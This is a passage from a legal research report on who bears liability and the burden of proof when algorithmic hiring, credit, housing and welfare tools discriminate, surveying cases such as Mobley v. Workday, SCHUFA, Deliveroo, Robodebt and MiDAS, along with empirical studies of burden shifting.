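It is also undecided how Workday would justify its tools. If it counts as the employer under Title VII, it presumably has the employer's burden of proving that a practice is job related "for the position in question". Workday knows how its software rates applicants, but its customers know the positions, of which there must be an enormous number. The age claim is easier to defend against, because Workday would only have to prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

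### When the evidence is at the other company

The claimants in *Mobley* have sued the developer, Workday, so the employers that use its software are outside the case. In April 2026 the claimants asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that she refused in May because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Under Workday's contracts, the customers own the data. Workday may release it under a court order, but Beeler did not think this amounted to control. A year earlier, Judge Lin had thought the same court-order exception would probably let Workday use the data to find and notify members of the collective.

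Because some employers had sent the claimants back to Workday, Beeler encouraged the parties to cooperate. The claimants' lawyers had also lost time. In the court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin pointed out that they had received Workday's customer list in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any third party by January.

Beeler also accepted that Workday's bias tests were confidential, because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. She held that Workday had not waived this protection by mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet. Lin upheld the decision in June.

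The confidentiality of a developer's test results could become a handicap if the burden of proof moves to the developer. Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, warns that a company risks losing that confidentiality if it relies on favourable results in its defence. If the burden moved to Workday, it would have to choose between disclosing its tests and finding other evidence.

The rejected applicant in the hypothetical case would more likely sue the employer, leaving the developer outside the case. An American court can still subpoena the developer but must protect it, as an outsider, from undue burden. Even a regulator's subpoena can fail, as in June 2026, when a federal court in Colorado declined to enforce two EEOC subpoenas against a company that screened people for an employer. Culicover and DeGroff (2026) conclude from the ruling that the agency's requests must have some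 connection to the charge it is investigating.

Kim and Eisler consider uncertainty about developers' liability a less important problem than claimants' lack of data. In *Mobley* the two problems are hard to separate, because whom the claimants sue affects which records they can get directly.

### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

A similar division has arisen under European data protection law. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the decisions.

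The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes such a decision when it calculates a person's credit score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused a loan in almost every case where the score was poor.

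The Court of Justice was worried about the same kind of gap as Lin. If the lender alone counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation, and the lender would owe her one it could not give, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Even if a hiring score also counts as a decision, the applicant may not be able to use *SCHUFA* against the developer. SCHUFA calculated scores from its own records, for its own business. A developer that processes applications on an employer's instructions is usually a "processor" under the GDPR, and the duty to explain belongs to the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data and would normally be the employer. The judgment also does not settle who must prove discrimination, since the case was about data protection.

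### What the AI Act makes developers tell deployers

The EU AI Act tries to make sure that the employer has something to explain. Developers of high-risk systems such as hiring tools must supply instructions that let the deployer interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions have to describe:

- the system's purpose, its accuracy and its known risks to fundamental rights
- its performance for particular groups of people, where appropriate
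- the measures for human oversight, and how to collect and read the logs

The developer must also examine its data for biases and keep technical documentation for ten years, but it only has to give that documentation to the authorities, not to customers or applicants. The deployer must follow the instructions and, if it controls the input data, make sure that data is relevant and representative. It must also tell people that it uses such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Each company must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

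In the invented case, these duties would make it hard for the employer to plead ignorance. If the instructions reported that women passed less often, the employer knew this when it bought the tool, and if they omitted the subject, it could have asked. The instructions would not tell the employer what its own settings did to 400 particular women, though, because the developer writes them for customers in general. An employer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's duties, but using an option that the developer designed and assessed probably doesn't count as a modification.

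These rules give the applicant no right to the instructions, although a national court might order the employer to produce them. The EU has also postponed the rules for hiring tools until December 2, 2027.

### Moving the cost by contract

A contract can decide whether the employer or the developer ultimately pays, but it cannot take away the applicant's claim. In *Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court said that an employer could not avoid its responsibilities by delegating discriminatory programs to others. An indemnity, a promise by the developer to cover the employer's losses, therefore protects the employer only as far as the developer is willing and able to pay.

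American courts may not enforce every indemnity. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let an apartment company make its architect pay the full cost of fixing buildings that violated disability law. The court reasoned that a company able to shift the full cost would have less reason to obey the law. The case was about housing and disability, and other courts could treat hiring software differently.

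A contract's terms on data can matter as much as its financial terms. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) concludes that Beeler's ruling on the applicant data depended almost entirely on the wording of Workday's contract. It advises employers to negotiate for access to their scoring data and any bias test results, and for the developer's help in litigation. Favro, in *AI Governance*, uses the ruling as guidance for drafting agreements that limit what a developer must produce. An employer that accepts such an agreement may later need the excluded material to meet its own burden of proof.

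### Three ways to divide liability

The law could hold the deployer liable, the developer, or both. The result differs most when nobody can tell which company caused the disparity.

| Who is liable to the applicant | The employer's settings caused the gap | The developer's model caused the gap | Nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer alone | Employer pays | Employer pays, and may have an indemnity | Employer pays |
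| Developer alone | Applicant loses | Developer pays | Applicant loses, unless the developer must disprove its part |
| Both, with a claim against each other | Either pays her, and the employer bears the cost | Either pays her, and the developer bears the cost | Either pays her, and they divide the cost |

Holding only the deployer liable is the simplest rule for the applicant, because she knows where she applied. EU employment law roughly follows this rule, since the employer is the usual defendant. The employer chose the tool and can refuse to buy one that lacks proper evidence, but a small employer has little bargaining power against a large developer. If a biased model rejects a few women at each of 1,000 companies, each company may have too few applicants to show a statistically significant disparity, and the developer does not have to defend its model in any of those cases.

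If only the developer were liable, a court would examine the model once, with evidence from many employers, as the claimants in *Mobley* hope. But each employer would have less reason to check its settings or keep records. The developer could blame those settings, and the applicant would have to prove otherwise with records held by an employer that faced no liability.

Joint liability better suits the way knowledge is divided between the two companies, because both would have a reason to keep evidence and the applicant would not have to prove which was at fault. British law comes close to joint liability. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employer is liable for discrimination by its agent, and the agent is liable too, though the courts appear not to have decided whether a software developer can be an agent. American law would move in the same direction if other courts followed Lin. But in *Northwest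 Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer liable under Title VII has no right to make a union that shared the blame contribute to the cost. The same reasoning would probably stop Workday from recovering a share from its customers, unless its contracts provide for one and a court enforces them.

Under the GDPR, companies involved in the same unlawful processing can each be liable to the victim for the entire damage, and one that pays can recover the others' shares. A company avoids liability if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties or ignored the controller's instructions, so a developer that followed instructions would usually not be liable.

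The main drawback of joint liability is that a cautious company could have to pay for a careless one. A developer might respond by removing useful settings or refusing small customers. The claim between the companies reduces this risk only if they can prove who caused what, which in the invented case means rerunning the 1,000 applications at the default settings. If one company has deleted what the test requires, a court could hold that company liable for the unexplained part of the gap.

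## How have challenges to AI decisions ended?

Few of the reported challenges to AI decisions have ended with a finding that the system discriminated. Tribunals in Finland and Italy made such findings when they could see the rule that had put people at a disadvantage. Several American companies settled before any finding, and the developer won the best-known American discrimination case to reach a full trial. People who challenged government systems often did better, partly because many of them had to prove only that the procedure was unfair.

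### A credit score with sex in the formula

In 2015 a Finnish man tried to buy building materials online on credit. The credit company, Svea Ekonomi, refused him, although he had no record of unpaid debts. It had scored him on his sex, first language, age and place of residence, using statistics on how often people with the same characteristics failed to pay. It had not looked at his income.

Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the national equality tribunal, which decided it in March 2018. The company's method gave men fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The man would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. These facts raised a presumption of discrimination, and the company could hardly prove that sex and language played no part, because they were in the formula. It could only argue that its statistics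 were sound. The tribunal found direct discrimination, banned the practice and threatened the company with a €100,000 fine if it continued.

The case was easy to prove because the system was a table of points and a public official had found out what was in it. Bias would be harder to see in a model that infers sex from hobbies and employment gaps.

### Deliveroo's rider ranking

Deliveroo's food delivery riders in Italy booked the coming week's shifts on Mondays, and a score determined when each of them could start booking. According to the unions' account, set out by the court that heard the case (Tribunale di Bologna, 2021), riders with the best scores could book from 11:00 and the others from 15:00 or 17:00, when fewer shifts remained. The unions also said that riders lost points if they cancelled with less than 24 hours' notice or failed to log in from the delivery area within 15 minutes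 of a shift's start. *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e tutela dei lavoratori* (Borzaga and Mazzetti, 2022) reports that someone who booked at 11:00 could get up to 40 hours of work a week, and someone who booked at 17:00 as little as two.

Three unions sued in December 2019, arguing that a rider who went on strike lost points in the same way as one who simply didn't turn up. EU law does not list striking as a protected characteristic, but the court followed a 2020 ruling of Italy's highest court that "personal beliefs" include trade union membership and activity. Borzaga and Mazzetti think the unions chose discrimination law partly for its lighter burden of proof. Discrimination law also let the unions sue in their own name on behalf of workers they could not identify, so no rider had to prove that he had lost a shift by striking.

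Deliveroo replied that the booking system was optional, that late cancellations did not affect the score, and that riders were always free not to work. It used these arguments to deny that strikers suffered a disadvantage, not to justify the ranking, although it could have tried to prove that the ranking was necessary to make sure enough riders turned up.

On December 31, 2020, the judge found that Deliveroo had indirectly discriminated against riders. According to Fassina (2021) in *L'algoritmo Franck, cieco ma non troppo*, Deliveroo's practice of correcting riders' scores after an accident or a fault on its site counted against it. Fassina ran the legal office of the union confederation behind the case, so he is not neutral, but the point is a good one because a company that could allow for accidents could also have allowed for strikes and illness.

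Deliveroo had scrapped the system eight weeks earlier and asked the judge to close the case. She refused, because the unions also wanted a declaration and damages, and Deliveroo had never accepted that they were right. Her refusal matters for AI because a company could otherwise avoid a ruling by updating its software. Bollettino ADAPT's *Algoritmi e lavoro tramite piattaforma digitale* reports that Deliveroo had to pay the unions €50,000 plus their costs, publish the ruling on its website, and publish an extract in a national newspaper.

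The unions won without seeing any code. Riders knew when they could book, and Deliveroo had published its conditions on cancelling. The rejected applicant in the invented case does not know her score or what lowered it.

A court in Palermo later ruled on the rating system of another delivery platform, Glovo. It held that the unions did not have to describe an actual incident of discrimination if the system had a real potential to discriminate. However, the discrimination claim about Glovo's facial recognition checks failed, as De Petris (2024) explains in *Il potenziale discriminatorio multifattoriale dell'algoritmo di Glovo*.

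### A presumption that the defendant rebutted

A Dutch case shows both stages of burden shifting. Robin Pocornie, a black master's student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, had to take exams at home during the pandemic. The university used Proctorio, a program that checks each student through a webcam before showing the questions. Pocornie said it repeatedly failed to detect her face, and she suspected the cause was her skin colour.

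Pocornie complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body. In December 2022 the Institute decided that discrimination was plausible, the first time it had done so for an algorithm, according to NL Times' *Anti-cheating webcam software may have discriminated based on skin color* (2022). Pocornie relied on her own experience and on research showing that face detection generally works less well on people with dark skin, and did not need Proctorio's code or error rates from its other users. Privacy International's *Free University must prove anti-cheating software did not discriminate* reports that the university then had ten weeks to prove that the software had not discriminated.

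On October 17, 2023, the Institute rejected Pocornie's claim about the software. The university had argued that students of all kinds had trouble with the program, according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023). Erasmus Magazine mentions Pocornie's glasses in its account of the ruling, which suggests that the Institute considered other causes of her login problems. The Institute also did not blame the university for failing to test the program for bias beforehand, because the university was under pressure during the pandemic and had relied on what Proctorio told it.

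That second point favors deployers, because if a university can rely on the developer's word, it has little reason to run its own tests. The ruling is also narrower than the headlines suggested. VU Amsterdam's own statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), describes it as a finding that no discrimination occurred "in this individual case", so the ruling leaves open whether Proctorio works worse for dark-skinned students in general.

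Pocornie won instead on the university's handling of her complaint, which took seven months. The Institute held that this delay was itself racial discrimination, and the university apologised. The Institute's rulings are not binding, but more than three-quarters of its findings of discrimination lead to measures, according to a government letter to the Dutch senate published by the Eerste Kamer (2025).

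In a similar British claim, Pa Edrissa Manjang, a courier for Uber Eats, argued that the company's facial recognition checks had locked him out because they make more mistakes with black faces. An employment tribunal let the claim proceed, but the parties settled in March 2024, before any ruling, and Manjang received compensation, according to Mezei and Träger in *The Digital Equality Turn in the EU*. Uber Eats therefore never had to show how often its checks failed for different groups.

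### American settlements

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that iTutorGroup, which hired people to teach English online to students in China, used software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The best evidence came from a rejected applicant who resubmitted the same application with a later date of birth and got an interview. The company denied wrongdoing, and in 2023 a court approved a $365,000 settlement (cited by Kim and Eisler). More than 200 applicants were affected, so the average was less than $1,825 each.

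The parties settled through a consent decree, which a judge approves and can enforce without deciding whether the claim was true. The alleged rule was also a simple age limit, which one pair of applications could expose.

Meta settled the Justice Department's first case on algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act in June 2022. The department had accused Meta of discriminating in how it chose who saw housing advertisements. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to change its system. The two sides reached the deal before the department filed the lawsuit, so no court tested the evidence.

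SafeRent, which scores rental applicants for landlords, settled a discrimination lawsuit in 2024. Mary Louis, a black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would have paid much of her rent. A landlord turned her down because of her SafeRent score. She and other tenants argued that the score disadvantaged black and Hispanic applicants because it counted credit history but ignored vouchers. In 2023 a judge refused to dismiss their main housing claim. SafeRent then agreed to pay about $2.3 million without admitting liability. For five years it may not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers, and any new score needs outside validation. The settlement gave the tenants something close to the proof of business necessity that a court could have required from SafeRent.

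### The case that went to trial

Cen and colleagues trace the case against CoreLogic, another tenant-screening company, from 2018 to 2026. Carmen Arroyo wanted her disabled son Mikhail to move into her apartment, but CoreLogic's tool, CrimSAFE, reported a disqualifying criminal record. The record was a 2014 shoplifting charge, for an offence below a misdemeanour, which the authorities had already dropped. The report to the landlord included none of these details.

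Arroyo and a fair housing organisation sued CoreLogic for race and disability discrimination. They obtained many documents, including the landlord's settings, but not the code that matched people to records. In 2023, after a ten-day trial, the judge ruled for CoreLogic on the housing claims. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld that result because the claimants had not proved a close enough causal link between CoreLogic's conduct and the refusal. It also reversed a small award to Mikhail under credit reporting law, so CoreLogic won on every claim.

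Both courts treated the landlord as the decision-maker because it had chosen which records would disqualify an applicant. But the landlord had also configured CrimSAFE to hide the details from its leasing staff, who saw only that a record existed and could not judge whether it mattered. Cen and colleagues point out that nobody looked at how the tool worked to examine this contradiction.

SafeRent chose what went into its score, whereas CoreLogic's customers chose the categories. In the invented case, the employer had given extra weight to recent experience, so a court that followed the CoreLogic decision would probably hold that the developer had not caused the rejection. The judge in *Mobley v. Workday* has taken a wider view of developers' liability but has made no finding on discrimination.

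### The defence that the tool only advised

Defendants often argue that the tool only advised a person, who then made the decision. This argument makes it harder for the claimant to prove that the tool caused the harm. It also makes it harder for many claimants to sue together, because each employee who used the tool may have exercised their own judgment. A judge who accepts the argument may also see no reason to order disclosure about the tool.

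The employer in the invented case cannot use this defence because its tool rejected people without any recruiter. If a recruiter had had to confirm each of the 740 rejections, the number of reversals would be good evidence of who decided, but only the employer would have it. Confirming 735 would mean the tool decided in practice, while reversing 300 would mean the recruiters' judgment made a real difference.

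In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two black homeowners allege that the insurer's software sends black customers' claims for extra scrutiny. Their survey of policyholders found that black claimants were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork. In 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall let part of the case continue, finding a plausible connection between State Farm's policy and the disparities, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023).

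State Farm admits to using almost two dozen automated tools but says that its employees handle each claim individually. It relies on *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, the case about managers' discretion, to argue that the homeowners cannot sue as a class. The homeowners need evidence about how employees respond to the tools. The first phase of discovery produced about 14,700 pages but no data on individual claims, and the judge refused to make State Farm hand over some of the training materials that might show whether employees follow the software. State Farm then asked the court to decide on that record whether the homeowners could sue as a class. In June 2025 the court refused and ordered the second phase of discovery.

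UnitedHealth says that nH Predict, a tool it uses in deciding whether to pay for care after a hospital stay, only guides its doctors. The patients in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth* used this defence against the company by suing for breach of contract, because their policy documents promised that physicians and clinical staff would make these decisions. They therefore have to prove that the tool replaced medical judgment, but they do not have to prove discrimination. They allege that UnitedHealth set targets to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the prediction.

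UnitedHealth asked the court to first consider only whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' own cases. The judge refused in September 2025 because this would mean litigating the whole case for those patients, and possibly again for the others. The court also ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, but not its source code or data. No court has yet found that nH Predict made the decisions in place of doctors.

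The defence worked in *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), about a refused study permit. Canadian immigration officers used Chinook, an Excel-based tool that displays several applications at once and offers ready-made reasons for refusal. The Federal Court accepted the government's description of Chinook as a way of displaying information, without seeing the material that could have tested that description. The applicants had to show that Chinook had restricted the officer's judgment, but the court considered the officer's notes barely relevant and the spreadsheets unnecessary, and the department had deleted the spreadsheets anyway.

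Chinook's ready-made reasons may matter more than its display. A Canadian officer who doubts an applicant's honesty has to contact her before refusing, but one who finds her evidence insufficient can refuse without contacting her. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, a lawyer for applicants, argues that Chinook's wording turns doubts about honesty into findings of insufficient evidence. No court has decided whether she is right. In *Jahanian v. Canada* (2024) the applicants conceded that they had raised the Chinook arguments too late, and the judge relied on other grounds to send their refusal back for a new decision.

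### Government decisions

When someone claims that a public body violated their right to fair procedures, American courts consider how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce mistakes, and what better safeguards would cost the government. The person can win by showing that the procedure is too error-prone or impossible to check, without proving that the decision in their own case was wrong.

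Eric Loomis lost his challenge to a prison sentence in Wisconsin. He had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge who sentenced him to six years had seen his scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its developer kept secret how the program weighted the information it used. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Loomis had received a fair hearing, because he could check the 21 facts about his criminal history that went into the scores and dispute the result. The court relied on studies of COMPAS from other states, although nobody had finished one on people in Wisconsin.

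Loomis also objected that COMPAS took account of his sex. The court put the burden on him to show that the judge had relied on sex as a factor, and he could not, because the judge had given other reasons for the sentence. This reasoning is close to the advisory defence. The court did require future scores to carry a written warning to judges, stating among other things that the weights are secret, but the warning gives defendants nothing to check.

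Houston's teachers did better when they challenged their school district's scores, which a private company calculated from pupils' test results using a secret method. The teachers' expert saw part of the code but could not reproduce the scores, because each one depended on the results of every other teacher. In 2017 the judge found that teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores and allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial.

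But the judge rejected two other claims, including one of unequal treatment. On those, the district needed only a rational reason for using the scores, and it could point to academic support for the general method, even though it had never checked the scores itself. The secrecy that helped the teachers on one claim did not matter on these because they had to prove something different. The district also argued that principals made the final decisions. The judge was unconvinced because the district aimed to remove 85% of teachers with ineffective ratings and assessed principals on whether they met their targets. The district settled by agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

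In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disabled people in Idaho challenged a formula that had cut their care budgets without explanation. They obtained nearly all the information about it, including the weights, the underlying data and each person's results. The state had built the fairly simple tool itself, so it could not claim a supplier's trade secret. The publisher of a copyrighted questionnaire that supplied much of the input objected to its use in people's appeals. The judge thought the risk of wrongly cutting someone's care outweighed the publisher's losses and let people use the relevant parts under a protective order. In 2016 he found the procedure unconstitutional and ordered the state to redesign the tool.

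### When silence counts as proof

Some governments have used computers to accuse people and left them to disprove the accusation. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud without human involvement. It compared claims with employers' records and sent questions to anyone whose figures didn't match. If people did not answer within ten days, or chose the wrong answer, MiDAS classified them as guilty of fraud. The agency then demanded up to four times the benefits they had received and began taking money from their wages.

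The state's auditor later reviewed more than 22,000 of these decisions and found that 93% involved no actual fraud. A federal appeals court used that figure when considering how likely the procedure was to produce mistakes. Officials argued that MiDAS had made the decisions, but the court held that the officials had put the system in place and enforced its results. The state suspended automated fraud decisions as part of one settlement and paid $20 million to about 3,000 people in another.

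Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2016, made welfare recipients disprove debts that a computer had estimated. The welfare department took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second half, when she earned nothing. The system counted A$500 of income in every fortnight, including those in which she had correctly reported none. She then had to explain the difference, often with payslips several years old, or the department demanded repayment.

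Australian law had never put the burden of proof on recipients. The government had to prove that a debt existed, and averaged income could not do so for anyone with irregular work. Tribunal member Terry Carney reached this conclusion in individual cases in 2017. The government did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish the rulings, and the scheme continued. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government agreed to a Federal Court order declaring that averaged income could not prove her debt.

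The government then refunded or cancelled debts worth about A$1.7 billion, and in 2021 a judge approved another A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and anyone who knew about the averaging could see the mistake. The scheme lasted so long mainly because the department treated its estimate as correct until someone produced evidence against it.

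### The record in one table

| Case | Who had to prove what | What carried weight | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svea Ekonomi (Finland) | Company: sex and language played no part | The points formula | Direct discrimination |
| Deliveroo (Italy) | Unions: a disadvantage; company: a justification | The booking rules, and the corrections Deliveroo did make | Indirect discrimination, €50,000 |
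| Vrije Universiteit (Netherlands) | University: the software did not discriminate | Other explanations for the login problems | No discrimination by the software |
| Uber Eats (UK) | No ruling | Repeated lockouts | Settlement |
| iTutorGroup (US) | EEOC: rejection because of age | Two applications with different birth dates | Consent decree, $365,000 |
| SafeRent (US) | Tenants: the score caused a disparity | The score ignored vouchers | Settlement, about $2.3 million |
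| CoreLogic (US) | Claimants: the tool caused the refusal | The landlord's choice of settings | Developer won |
| *Huskey* (US) | Homeowners: the tools cause a disparity | A survey, so far | Pending |
| *Lokken* (US) | Patients: the tool replaced doctors | The insurer's written promises, so far | Pending |
| *Mehrara* (Canada) | Applicants: the tool restricted the officer | The government's description of the tool | Challenge to the tool failed |
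| *Loomis* (US) | Defendant: unfair or improper use of the score | The judge's other reasons | Sentence upheld, warnings required |
| Houston teachers (US) | Teachers: no way to check the scores | The expert could not reproduce them | Settlement after a partial win |
| *K.W.* (US) | Recipients: an unfair procedure | The formula, its data and the lack of testing | Recipients won |
| MiDAS (US) | Agency in law, recipients in practice | The auditor's 93% | Settlements |
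| Robodebt (Australia) | Government in law, recipients in practice | Averages cannot show fortnightly income | Government conceded |

### The challenges nobody brought

Nobody can calculate a success rate from this table, because it leaves out most people who had grounds to complain. Kim and Eisler note that many of them never learn that an algorithm assessed them. Nearly everyone in the table had some visible sign that a system was involved, such as a score, an error message or a demand for money, but the rejected applicant got an email that a recruiter could have written.

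Even people who know about a decision rarely contest it. According to the complaint in *Lokken*, only 0.2% of policyholders appeal against a refusal, and more than 90% of the appeals succeed. On those figures, of every 10,000 patients refused, 20 appeal and at least 18 win. The appeals don't establish how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong, because patients with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal. In Michigan, measuring the error rate took an auditor with access to all the decisions.

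The list also depends on which cases researchers can find. Cen and colleagues started with a casebook, news reports and cases they already knew, then followed the citations. They note that courts often decide disputes over evidence in orders that are hard to find. Settlements are also hard to interpret. A company may settle because its system discriminates or because defending it would cost more than the settlement, and the amount paid does not show which.

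Suspicions of discrimination can also be mistaken. In 2019 several couples complained that Apple's credit card, issued by Goldman Sachs, had given wives much lower limits than their husbands, although they shared their finances. New York's financial regulator examined data on about 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination, which the couples could not have learned from their own credit limits.

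## Does shifting the burden change who wins?

Shifting the burden of proof changes the result of some discrimination cases, but probably not many. It helps claimants who have some evidence and a close case, but does little for those with almost no evidence. Nobody has measured the effect precisely, because most disputes end without a published decision. The best evidence comes from ordinary discrimination law, where people rather than AI systems usually made the decisions.

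### Britain and Australia compared

British and Australian discrimination laws are similar, but in direct discrimination cases the burden shifts in the UK and mostly does not in Australia. Alysia Blackham (2025), in *Proving Discrimination: Addressing the Problem of Proof*, used this difference to assess what burden shifting achieves. She studied age discrimination, mainly at work, and drew on four kinds of evidence:

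- 1,208 UK employment tribunal decisions, published between February 2017 and April 2019
- 108 Australian cases, published up to the end of 2017
- interviews with 101 experts, including lawyers, union officials and staff of equality bodies
- a survey of 76 lawyers and advocates in both countries

A lack of evidence was an issue in 87 of the UK decisions and often decided the outcome. In 28, the tribunal expressly held that the burden had not shifted. Other claimants had so little evidence that the question never arose. In Australia, a lack of evidence was an issue in 32 of the 108 cases.

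These figures are 7% of the British decisions and 30% of the Australian ones, but the difference can't be attributed to burden shifting. The notes to Blackham's earlier article, *Enforcing rights in employment tribunals* (2021), show that the British decisions include claims that failed because the claimant missed a deadline or did not pay a deposit. In such cases the tribunal had no reason to weigh the evidence. In Australia, confidential conciliation resolves most complaints, so the published cases are an unusual minority.

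Of the 33 advocates whose survey answers Blackham reports, 28 said the difficulty of proving discrimination had been at least fairly influential when clients decided not to pursue a claim, including six who called it determinative. But the survey covered both countries, so it does not show whether the British rule makes people more willing to sue.

### Close cases

Blackham's stronger evidence comes from individual cases. In *James v Coedffranc Community Council* (2018), three people interviewed the candidates for a job. Two gave the claimant their top marks, but the third, a councillor, marked him so low that he did not get the job. Her notes recorded the ages of only the two oldest applicants, and circled the age of the younger person who was appointed. The tribunal shifted the burden to the council, which could not prove that age played no part in the decision.

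The clearest example is the Australian case *Carr v Blade Repairs* (2010). A dismissed worker said his employer had told him that its clients "don't want young blokes working on the wind farms anymore". The employer denied it, and the judge could not decide whom to believe. The worker won because an unfair dismissal law then in force put the burden of proof on the employer.

In an earlier case, a man who sued the City of Sydney had the burden of proof. He said his age was the reason the council had not interviewed him. The council denied this, and he lost because he had no other evidence. Blackham thinks a shifting burden could change the result in cases like this. The British rule might not have helped him, however, because a claimant needs more than a difference in age and a rejection to shift the burden.

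British lawyers told Blackham that the rule has a limited effect. One said that it rarely decides a case, because a tribunal has usually formed a view by the time it has heard all the evidence. British parties also have to disclose relevant documents, whoever has the burden. Even before the rule existed, a tribunal could infer discrimination if an employer failed to explain suspicious treatment, and the rule made inferring it compulsory.

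Blackham concludes that shifting the burden can be critical in finely balanced cases, especially those about recruitment, where the employer usually has most of the evidence. She supports introducing the shift in Australia for that reason, but does not think it can overcome the imbalance of information between workers and employers.

She reached this conclusion by reading the decisions and judging which would have come out differently under the other rule, since she could not observe the same cases under both. In 2024 Queensland passed a rule modelled on the British one, which might have provided a better test by letting researchers compare cases before and after the change. But in 2025 the state postponed the rule indefinitely.

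### A stronger presumption that employers can easily rebut

Australia already has a rule that seems more generous to workers than the British one. Under the Fair Work Act 2009, the main federal employment law, a worker who alleges that an employer acted against her for a prohibited reason does not have to produce evidence of that reason. The court presumes it unless the employer proves otherwise. The claimant in *Efobi*, who failed to shift the burden under section 136 of the UK's Equality Act, would not have had to shift it under the Australian rule.

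In practice the presumption has achieved less than its wording suggests, and one of Blackham's interviewees called the reversed burden a "façade". In *Barclay* (2012), a case about union activity, Australia's High Court held that an employer can rebut the presumption with the decision-maker's testimony about the reasons for the decision. Courts are likely to accept a sincere reason even if it is irrational. Blackham cites research by Chapman, Love and Gaze, who contrast this approach with a broader one in which the court considers for itself whether the stated reason is connected to the prohibited one. Claimants are more likely to win under the broader approach, but courts mostly use the narrow one.

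The Australian Capital Territory, the area around Canberra, considered a similar presumption. Its law reform council wanted to shift the burden as soon as a claimant proved unfavourable treatment. The government thought this might limit the right to a fair trial, and in 2016 it adopted a weaker rule that also requires some evidence of the reason for the treatment, as in the UK. Blackham lists ten cases in which claimants did not have enough evidence to trigger the rule. She also found three successful claims, but none seems to have needed it. In one, the official's written reasons relied on the claimant's criminal record, a protected attribute.

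Claimants under the two Australian rules fail at different points. The territory's claimants often cannot raise the presumption, while Fair Work Act claimants raise it automatically but then have to overcome a manager's denial. A rule that only makes the presumption easier to raise may therefore have little effect on who wins.

### American win rates

Disparate impact law places a heavier burden on American employers than disparate treatment law does, but claimants have not found it easier to win. *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?* (Selmi, 2006) reviewed 301 federal disparate impact cases from selected years between 1983 and 2002. Claimants succeeded in 19.2% of the appeals and 25.1% of the trial court cases. These successes include cases in which the claimant only survived an attempt to end the case early, and without them the trial court figure falls to 16.9%. Other studies found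 a success rate of about 35% for employment discrimination claims in general.

His figures also allow a rough test of the burden's effect, because the rule changed twice in this period. *Wards Cove* moved the burden of persuasion on business justification to claimants in 1989, and Congress moved it back to employers in late 1991. If this burden decided many cases, claimants should have done worse between the two changes.

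| Trial court decisions from | Who had to persuade the court on justification | Claimants' successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 and 1987 | Employer | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| 1991 | Mostly the claimant | 10 of 35 (29%) |
| 1996, 1999 and 2002 | Employer | 12 of 80 (15%) |

Claimants' success rate fell by about half after Congress adopted the rule that was better for them. *Decline of Title VII Disparate Impact* (Songer, 2005) found a similar fall in randomly selected cases brought by black claimants.

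The new burden rule is unlikely to have caused the fall. Songer attributes part of it to an increase in the share of cases decided by conservative judges, whose views also mattered more after 1991. The 1991 Act also allowed damages for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact, so lawyers had a reason to present their best cases as intentional discrimination. Many early claimants had won because the employer made little or no effort to show that its test predicted good work. Selmi argues that employers began to win such cases as they commissioned proper studies.

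Many of the successful claimants may not have needed disparate impact law, because 21 of the 43 claims that succeeded in the trial courts also succeeded as disparate treatment claims.

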